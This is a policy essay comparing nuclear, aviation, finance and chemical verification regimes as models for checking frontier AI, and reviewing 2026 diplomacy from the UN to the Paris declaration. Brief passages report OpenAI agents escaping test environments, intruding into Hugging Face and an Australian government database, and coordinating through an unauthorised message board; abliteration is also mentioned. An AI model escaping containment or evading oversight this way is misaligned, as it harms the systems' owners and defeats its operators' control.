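The ratings are one researcher's judgement. The easiest tool to introduce, a database of public information, would reveal the least about an unreleased model, because a company can keep a secret model out of the press. The IAEA uses open sources mainly to corroborate what states declare and what its inspectors find. An AI database would have few declarations and no inspection findings to check against. It could still show that a company had bought far more chips than its announced models seemed to need, which would give a government a reason to ask questions.

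None of the three tools measures what a model can do, so inspectors would still have to test the models they found.

### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Krawec notes that critics often dismiss the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because of differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states. Their best argument is that an AI model's ability has no unit comparable to the kilogram. Two laboratories with good scales will agree on whether a sample contains eight kilograms of plutonium, but a model's measured ability can depend heavily on the test settings. UK AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task that models could complete rose sevenfold when it gave them more tokens.

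Stealing nuclear material also means physically removing it, so a theft of 8 kg leaves 8 kg missing from the stock. Copying an AI model leaves the original untouched, so accounting would show no loss. The copy can be used immediately on suitable computers, which would make a detection goal of one month far too slow. Critics can add that governments had seen what nuclear weapons do before they agreed to inspections, and that states without such weapons received help with civilian nuclear power in return. AI companies and their governments have been offered no comparable bargain, and many of them doubt that the danger is as great.

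Defenders of the analogy reply that the counterpart to plutonium is chips, not ability. The IAEA tracks the material that any bomb needs rather than a country's ability to design one, and chips play a similar role in training a frontier model. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses this argument to support an agreement that caps training compute and monitors data centres. It cites early research suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing.

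The same article draws on another nuclear precedent, the monitoring of weapons tests. Australia has no nuclear weapons, but it helped rescue the test-ban treaty in 1996 and hosts 21 of its monitoring facilities. The article argues that Australia could play a similar part in AI because it has no frontier companies to protect, though it acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. The test-ban treaty has never come into force, yet its monitoring network operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Countries could therefore start building AI monitoring before they agree on a treaty. However, an explosion sends waves through the ground and the air that sensors can detect, and a training run in a concealed data centre may produce no such signal.

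Nuclear material compares better with chips than with AI ability, but the comparison weakens as developers learn to do more with less compute. If the significant quantity of plutonium, now 8 kg, fell by two-thirds every year, inspectors would have to search for less than 100 g after four years. Many large training runs would still last long enough for monthly checks to catch them.

Negotiators could still learn from the significant quantity that a threshold can be useful without being exact. The IAEA chose round figures that allow for losses in manufacturing, and applies them to countries with very different levels of skill. An AI agreement could likewise set a warning level, such as completing a particular simulated network attack within a fixed budget. The level would need frequent revision as models improved and tests leaked. If all the members had to vote on each revision, it would probably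 come too late. But governments might be reluctant to let technical staff revise the level alone, because the staff would in effect decide whose models came under the rules.

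## How do aviation, finance and chemical safety bodies check what countries do?

Most international checking is more routine than weapons inspection, which looks for things that a state may be hiding. In aviation and finance, international bodies check whether national authorities are doing their jobs. In chemical safety, common rules let one country rely on another's laboratory tests. These arrangements leave most contact with private companies to national authorities, so governments may find it easier to accept something similar for AI.

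| | Aviation | Finance | Chemical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Its role | Audits national aviation authorities | Evaluates national systems against money laundering and terrorist financing | Sets common test methods and laboratory rules |
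| Who pays | Member states, which also lend auditors | Member governments, which also supply assessors | Companies pay for tests, and governments fund the OECD's work |
| Who has access | ICAO to the authority, national inspectors to airlines and aircraft | Assessors to officials, documents and some businesses | National inspectors to laboratories and their records |
| What follows failure | Other states may restrict flights | Public listing and stricter checks by foreign banks | Regulators may reject the study |

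### Auditing the regulators in aviation

ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for international flights, and each state applies them to its own airlines, airports and aircraft makers. ICAO began auditing the states in 1999, after accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine the government authority that supervises the airlines, not the airlines themselves.

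ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how ICAO audited states' safety oversight from 2022 to 2024. Auditors used a standard list of 790 questions, and a state's score was the share of applicable questions that it passed. For example, if 90 questions don't apply to a state because it builds no aircraft, passing 490 of the other 700 gives it a score of 70%. The world average at the end of 2024 was 68.67%.

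Aviation auditors record a failure if they cannot obtain enough evidence that a state complies. In AI testing, missing evidence often favours the company, because a tester who finds no dangerous ability has nothing to report. An AI regime could apply the aviation rule to records, so that a company without proper test logs would fail.

States have found it easier to write rules than to apply them. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores rose by 9.6 percentage points on the parts of the audit that cover laws, regulations, organisation, staff and guidance, but by only about 3.7 points on the parts that cover licensing, surveillance and fixing known problems. In air navigation, ICAO found that states often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions, without making clear what inspectors should verify or how.

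ICAO used to audit every member in a fixed cycle, about 40 a year. In 2013 it moved to continuous monitoring, in which it collects information between visits and chooses which states to visit partly by risk. It can also send a state a mandatory information request, and may record a failure if the answer is late or incomplete.

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to all its members.

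### How other states respond to poor oversight

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so its findings have force only if other states act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether a foreign authority meets ICAO standards through its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, and gives a Category 2 rating to a country that fails. International Airport Review's *FAA has determined Pakistan's safety standards to be inefficient* explains that airlines from such a country cannot start new services to the United States.

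The European Union bans some airlines outright. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports 154 banned airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers inadequate, so a well-run airline can be banned because its home regulator is weak. In June 2026 the EU lifted its ban on Kyrgyz airlines, and the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes 20 years of progress in the country's oversight.

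The evidence that audits improve safety is encouraging but indirect. Among states audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, ICAO counted 50 score increases, averaging about 21 points, and 39 decreases, averaging about 15. Fatal accidents have also become rarer since 1999, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other measures contributed.

ICAO has only 114 auditors on its roster, and the experts it borrows from member states have other jobs. States postponed ten planned activities between 2022 and 2024. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, had never been audited, but this gap is small because the other 187 states oversee 99% of international air traffic. By contrast, an AI body that could not audit the United States or China would miss most frontier AI development.

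### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor gave false readings. The FAA had certified the aircraft as safe, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development without ensuring that the relevant FAA staff fully understood the change. Other countries' aviation authorities had largely relied on the FAA's approval.

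ICAO's standards require states to supervise people who carry out safety work for their aviation authority, and ICAO holds states responsible for any work they delegate. ICAO's auditors can check whether an authority has procedures for this supervision. They do not examine aircraft software, so a good audit score could not have shown that the 737 MAX was safe.

AI regulators would face a worse version of the same difficulty, because developers run many of the tests and know far more about their models than officials do. An international auditor that examined only the regulator would depend on the regulator's ability to challenge the company. The auditor could reduce this risk by choosing a few models at random and asking the regulator to show how it had checked the developer's results, including any changes made after the test.

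The case also shows the value of letting countries stop relying on another country's approval. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before allowing it to fly again. An AI agreement that required members to accept each other's approvals would similarly need to let them suspend acceptance when new evidence appeared.

### Peer pressure in finance

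The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. In its "mutual evaluations", officials and experts assess a country other than their own. Regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also conduct evaluations, and FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2026) sets out common procedures to make the results comparable.

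FATF (2022) described the procedures for its latest round of evaluations in advance. Assessors examine whether a country has the required laws and institutions, then separately judge whether these work in practice, and the country has to demonstrate both. After a visit, the team drafts a report, discusses it with the country and brings it to a meeting of all the members for approval. The members normally discuss only two or three reports at each meeting, and a country's evaluations are meant to be 5 to 11 years apart.

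FATF began judging effectiveness separately because countries could pass laws without enforcing them. In a 2022 review of its own results, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had serious difficulty making them effective. An AI body that checked only whether governments had testing laws could record similar progress while dangerous models went untested.

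FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public list. The "grey list" names those that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. In June 2026 it had 22 entries, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. A second, stricter list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter checks to dealings with Myanmar.

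The pressure on countries that FATF lists comes largely from banks, which may ask more questions about payments to those countries or stop handling them. FATF itself has no power to impose fines or other sanctions. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output.

Listing also appears to lead countries to change their laws. In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. Recent removals are weaker evidence. *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the DRC off* (Prickett, 2026) reports that these four countries had strengthened their rules before FATF delisted them in October 2026. But FATF removes only countries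 that make such improvements, so their removal cannot show whether they would have acted without being listed.

Pressure from listing does not always produce reform. FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform at the same October meeting, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). Iran and North Korea have remained on the strictest list for years. Listing works best against a country that needs foreign banks and has the means to reform. None of the 22 entries in June was among the world's 20 largest economies, so the recent lists offer little evidence about how an AI superpower would respond.

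### One chemical test, accepted in many countries

In the 1970s, American regulators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked safety data on drugs and pesticides. Governments responded with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for how laboratories must plan, carry out and record safety studies. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used these rules as the basis for a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

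Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany, Japan and the United States, and all three governments want to know whether it irritates the skin. The company can pay for one study, which works as follows:

1. The laboratory uses an OECD test guideline, which specifies matters such as the doses, the number of samples and the measurements to take.
2. It follows Good Laboratory Practice. One person is responsible for the study, staff write a plan in advance and keep the raw data, and a separate quality team checks their work.
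3. A national authority inspects the laboratory regularly and can audit individual studies.
4. Regulators in the other countries accept the data without requiring the company to repeat the test.

The governments must accept the data, but they don't have to reach the same decision. Germany could ban the pesticide using the same study Japan relied on when allowing it. Separating the data from the decision could suit AI, since governments may agree on how often a model completed a simulated attack but disagree about whether that is too dangerous.

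The system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year by the OECD's estimate, and it spares many laboratory animals. Countries outside the OECD can join, as Brazil, India and Singapore have. To maintain trust, participating countries send teams to evaluate each other's inspection programmes. If a laboratory seriously breaks the rules, its national authority can remove its compliant status and warn the other countries, and regulators can reject its studies.

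A laboratory could keep good records and follow a guideline perfectly but still miss a danger because the guideline is outdated. Replacing a guideline often takes years, because several laboratories usually have to test the same substances and obtain similar results before governments approve a new method.

A chemical also stays the same after testing, so a sound study of its effects on skin can remain useful for decades. But a developer can change an AI model within days, so mutual acceptance would have to cover one version at a time, and each result would need an expiry date.

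AI institutes also don't yet have the equivalent of an OECD test guideline. Even on school mathematics, three of them got matching scores for one model only after comparing their work. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, forbids countries from repeating tests under its certification systems so they can't use extra testing as a trade barrier. A similar ban for AI would be premature because evaluators still need repeat tests to find their own mistakes.

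### A proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in its proposal for an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries, much as ICAO audits them. National regulators would deal with the companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them.

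Under this proposal, national regulators would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train and release any model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that train such models would need a second, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The organisation would adjust the compute threshold as training methods improved.

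Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse to import products if an uncertified country had supplied any of the AI behind them, and they could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, because governments often hope that somebody else will punish a rule-breaker. A country that failed to enforce the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate.

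Leaving inspections to national regulators would also give international staff fewer chances to learn or leak technical secrets, because they would not need routine access to the most advanced companies. Countries too small to run their own AI regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies.

To set a sensible compute threshold, the organisation would still have to know how efficient the best training methods had become, which a leading state might not want to disclose. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, as governments sometimes share intelligence with nuclear inspectors without naming the source. They acknowledge that other members might find such a recommendation less persuasive.

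### What if the United States refused to join?

If most other rich countries formed the organisation without the United States, which has most of the leading AI computing power, they would have to decide whether to ban American AI.

An import ban would hurt American companies, but it could hurt the members more. If members accounted for 40% of a company's sales, the company would lose 40% of its revenue, while the members would lose all access to its models. The members would also have to block products made with American AI. A software company could use an American model to write its code without leaving any obvious sign, so customs officials would have little hope of enforcing the rule.

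Export restrictions would also put little pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Other countries have some leverage, since factories in Taiwan make many of those chips with Dutch machines. But cutting off the United States would damage their own industries and risk retaliation. Aviation restrictions do much less harm to the countries that impose them. The United States can manage without new flights from Pakistan far more easily than Europe could without American AI.

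A trade ban would also do little about models that companies keep for internal use, because the danger from them might come from theft or loss of control, which can happen without any export.

Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that if a key state left, others might drop the compulsory trade restrictions one after another, and the agreement might collapse. They propose starting with a small group if necessary and expanding it later. That would help if the group included the main producers, or if enough large markets joined to make staying out expensive.

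A dispute at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), another of the proposal's models, shows how a powerful state can obstruct new rules. IMO members agreed on a carbon-pricing system for ships in 2025, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the system's formal launch later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports that an American official said in November 2026 that the system "will never be enforced".

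IMO talks in December produced a weaker text but no carbon price. According to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), any such price would start in 2029 at the earliest. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a carbon price imposes a direct cost on trade, and the IMO's existing safety rules still apply. But the United States helped to stop the plan even though it does not dominate shipping as it does AI.

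Members could instead make an offer to individual companies. An American developer that wanted to sell in Europe or Japan could accept testing by a certified regulator even if the US government stayed out. The EU's air safety list allows Iran Air to fly to Europe only with certain types of aircraft, and members could similarly approve a particular version of an AI model for particular uses. The US government could still forbid the company to cooperate, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

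### What suits abilities that change every month

Continuous monitoring is the part of the aviation system that AI regulators could most usefully copy. An international body could ask a national regulator whether a company had started using a stronger model, set a deadline of days for the answer, and treat a missing answer as a failure. If the regulator reported a serious danger, the body could alert all members at once, as ICAO does. Countries wouldn't need to agree on a common test of models' hacking or biology capabilities to do this.

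Audits of regulators would also remain useful as models changed. Auditors could check whether a regulator can obtain a model before staff begin using it, employs people who can test it, and can legally stop its use. They should also examine what the regulator did in real cases, because countries can easily adopt rules without applying them, as they have in aviation and finance.

The audit questions would have to be general enough to last. ICAO gave states more than eight months to prepare for its latest set of questions, whereas OpenAI's best score on one hacking exercise nearly tripled in three months. A rule that named a particular exercise and pass mark might be obsolete before the first audit, but one that required regulators to retest after every major update could stay in force for years.

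AI institutes could adopt much of Good Laboratory Practice now. The testing network already advises evaluators to plan tests in advance and keep full logs, and institutes could also let others inspect their work. A government that distrusted a conclusion could then at least examine how the testers reached it, but transcripts containing dangerous information would need special protection.

Automatic acceptance of test results will take longer, as will certificates that a model is below a dangerous level, because both require institutes to test the same model separately and agree on what it can do. Trade penalties based on capability scores require the same agreement, because a country facing an expensive ban would challenge every prompt, token limit and scoring rule behind the score. Until the methods improve, members could base penalties on conduct that is easier to prove, such as refusing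 access, hiding a model or falsifying records.

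## What have governments and companies agreed to?

No international agreement yet lets governments punish a company for hiding a model or turning testers away. Companies' binding duties come from domestic and EU law, such as the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Between 21 September and 9 November 2026, governments and companies added a public request, a set of promises, and a plan for an incident hotline between the United States and China, none of which is a treaty.

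### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The list stayed open, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission.

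The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

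The wording leaves a lot open. A company can promise to test its own models, but making testing mandatory for its competitors requires a law, which the signatories did not promise to pass. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, or only supplying common tools and arranging access for national institutes.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would tie testing directly to diplomacy, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. If the threshold were a hacking task of ten hours, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether to meet, because UK AISI's estimates for the best models fell on both sides of that level, depending on the token budget. The call also leaves open whether states should meet when a company merely cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI could not with Astra.

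Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China together hold about nine-tenths of the leading AI computing power, and several of the larger countries that share the rest had not signed either. The signatories are mostly customers of the frontier companies, so their main leverage is control over those companies' access to their markets.

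### What the Security Council heard

Two days after the call appeared, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should take up the subject because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

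Recent incidents made the argument more persuasive. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) dates that intrusion to June, three months earlier.

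The Council invited four outside speakers, whose requests Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

- Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats.
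- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
- Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

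Bengio also called for frontier AI licensing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

Amodei's last request is the closest to international verification as the UN's scientific advisers define it. Delangue's would probably help evaluators most in the short term, because transcripts have exposed many faulty tests and hidden incidents. But some traces would contain working attacks or trade secrets, so somebody would have to edit them or restrict who could read them.

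Delangue also complicated the case for common safety standards. Reuters reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A standard that credited models for refusing every hacking request would have rewarded the restrictions that hindered the defenders.

The governments disagreed about who should be in charge. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, as saying of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Miliband wanted a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and create a global system for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

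China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China could support oversight in principle and still refuse to let foreign testers into its laboratories.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to decide its own controls, and said any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Either country can veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules for now.

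### Why the United States objects

The Trump administration's main argument is economic. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of American partners in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. He wanted free-market countries to work together so that their entrepreneurs and researchers could contribute to the next breakthroughs. At the Security Council, Kratsios similarly told allies that the US wanted them to share in the benefits.

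The second argument is that a country that slows its own companies under an agreement it cannot verify may fall behind a rival, such as China, that cheats. Borenstein and Peltz report that, the day before the Council met, President Trump said the US would reject efforts to control AI as it tries to win the race to develop it. The objection about cheating is serious because verification methods are immature.

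American officials could add that the burden would be lopsided. Most inspections would take place in the United States, because it has most of the computing power, while other members would hold most of the votes. The Center on International Cooperation quotes Kratsios as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which suggests he worries that talks about shared tests would lead to foreign control over American companies.

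These arguments are stronger against a powerful new institution than against shared tests or timely warnings. Australia did not build the agent that entered its database, and it had no say in how OpenAI contained it. Countries in that position will want some way to check American models whether or not the US joins a global body. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader. However, isolation does the US relatively little harm as long as other countries depend on its models.

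### The Paris declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered around 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and classes it as a diplomatic statement. The declaration contains no penalties or deadlines.

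| Subject | What the signatories say they will do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | A commitment |
| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | An agreement, with nobody named to decide what is sensitive |
| National standards | Comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | A commitment, but its content depends on the country |
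| Outside testing | Developers support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | A commitment with several qualifiers |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to stop models, including during training and internal use | A commitment covering models "within their control" |
| Emergent capabilities | Developers' internal rules require real-time monitoring | Developers "recognize the importance" of this |
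| Incident alerts | Align how they classify incidents and share timely warnings | Signatories "recognize the value" of this |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | A commitment |

The common framework is to cover misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. The signatories mention the testing network as a way to make methods and results more comparable, but give it no new money or powers.

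Publishing results in a standard format would make it easier to notice when two institutes disagree. To find out why, the institutes would also need each other's code and transcripts. It would help if the repository included benchmarking tools and protocols, but any test questions posted there might end up in the training data of the next models. The most worrying findings, such as those on pathogens, are also the ones governments are most likely to class as sensitive.

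In the declaration, developers promise without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration does not specify who judges what is appropriate. Under existing arrangements, developers largely choose their evaluators and decide what to show them, so a company could keep this promise without giving access to any new evaluators. The leaders who signed the September call had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access.

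The clause on national standards is stricter, because it also requires "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". It works well when a developer's national authority has set demanding standards, but if the authority has set none, the developer has nothing to comply with. The declaration leaves each state to supervise its own developers, much as states supervise their own airlines, but it has no equivalent of ICAO's audits of how well states do this.

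The signatories do not define "emergent capabilities". To monitor them in real time, a developer would have to test a model repeatedly during training and while staff use it. Those tests would mostly find abilities that somebody had thought to look for. The monitoring clause does not require a company to tell anyone if it discovers a dangerous new ability. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the passage on alerts, where the signatories see value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm".

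The shutdown clause explicitly covers training and internal use, while rules that apply only at release do not. Developers cannot use it to shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The declaration does not require an outsider to check that a shutdown mechanism works or specify when a company must use it.

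The signatories agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents, but have not yet agreed to create one. The promise to whistleblowers is firmer and could help verification soon, since employees often know things that no test reveals. But many people who build frontier models work in the United States, which did not sign, so they would have to rely on American protections such as California's.

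### Three copies and two lists of signatories

Governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Dutch version includes the urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" among its points of consensus. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same wording, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification.

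The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which may explain the difference. The difference has little practical effect. The word does not appear in any of the commitments in the Dutch copy, so the signatories who accepted it agreed that verification was urgent but did not promise to do any.

The lists of names differ more. Canada lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's research group LawZero. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

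France, Japan and the UK accepted the Paris declaration, though they had not been on the early list of signatories to the September call. They may have found the declaration easier to sign because it proposes no new institution and contains no capability thresholds. Germany, Australia and Singapore, which had signed the call, are on neither Paris list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the US, China, Google and Meta also did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

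CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A shared limit would be a level of risk at which every signatory had to stop, such as a model being able to carry out a certain kind of attack without help. Without one, two companies can follow the declaration while accepting very different risks.

The signatories set no date for a common evaluation framework. They could reasonably argue that the framework has to come before any limits, because a limit is hard to enforce until testers agree on how to measure it, but a date would have made that argument more convincing. They could also have agreed on limits that don't depend on a precise score, such as a pause whenever a company cannot rule out that a model has reached the company's own highest danger level.

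### What the companies want

Several of the largest developers now ask for tougher rules than they accepted in Paris. In the weeks before mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release, and a single body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft.

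All three wanted the United States to lead. An American regulator could act faster than a UN body and would already have authority over most of the companies. But foreign governments would again have to trust the regulator's conclusions, the problem international verification is supposed to solve. At the Security Council, Altman and Amodei also asked for international standards. The two requests are compatible if the American body lets other countries examine its evidence.

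Amodei has since called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Those details matter because a company thinking of slowing down needs to know that its competitors have done so too.

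Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, is the most detailed corporate position. It argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes limits that tighten as AI systems do more AI research on their own. Internationally, Microsoft wants governments to agree on compatible test specifications, rules of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and to run joint exercises. They could then recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods were equivalent.

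This resembles how countries accept each other's chemical safety data. It would also save Microsoft from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposal. That is no reason to reject it, but governments should decide for themselves which methods count as equivalent. Microsoft suggests building on existing industry standards, with governments setting the requirements and making the final decisions.

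A company that supports regulation gives up little until a legislature acts on that support. Its voluntary actions in the meantime are a better measure of its sincerity. Any of the Paris signatories could immediately drop the qualifiers and publish its terms for admitting outside evaluators.

### The UN's new bodies and the British G20 plan

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help countries reach agreement. Stokel-Walker traces them to earlier steps, including the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which all 193 member states committed to cooperating more on AI.

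The panel assesses existing research, so it is closer to a scientific review than to an inspectorate. It can still move quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that just as the General Assembly opened in September, the panel described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A government with no testing institute of its own can use such a brief to understand an incident, but not to find out whether a company's unreleased model would do the same.

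The Global Dialogue's strength is that every country can take part, including those with no frontier company and no seat in the testing network. Interest is high, and AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But such a large group will find it hard to agree on anything as specific as a test.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and hopes to make more progress there. The G20 is a forum of major economies that includes the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the discussions, and Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during the presidency.

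The G20 includes the governments that matter most for frontier AI and is small enough to negotiate. But its declarations do not bind members, and because it works by consensus, the United States could block or weaken any text that resembled a new governance structure. Britain might do better to seek agreement on common tests and incident reports, which fit the American position better than an inspectorate would.

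### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed neither text, but they made a narrow deal with each other. At the end of a three-day summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also promised to improve crisis communications between their armed forces.

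*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it an AI dialogue. The accounts otherwise match closely, and neither mentions inspections, joint tests or limits on what companies may build.

As of 17 November, the U.S.-China AI talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted a channel through which each government could quickly alert the other when a model from its own country was involved in a serious incident. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

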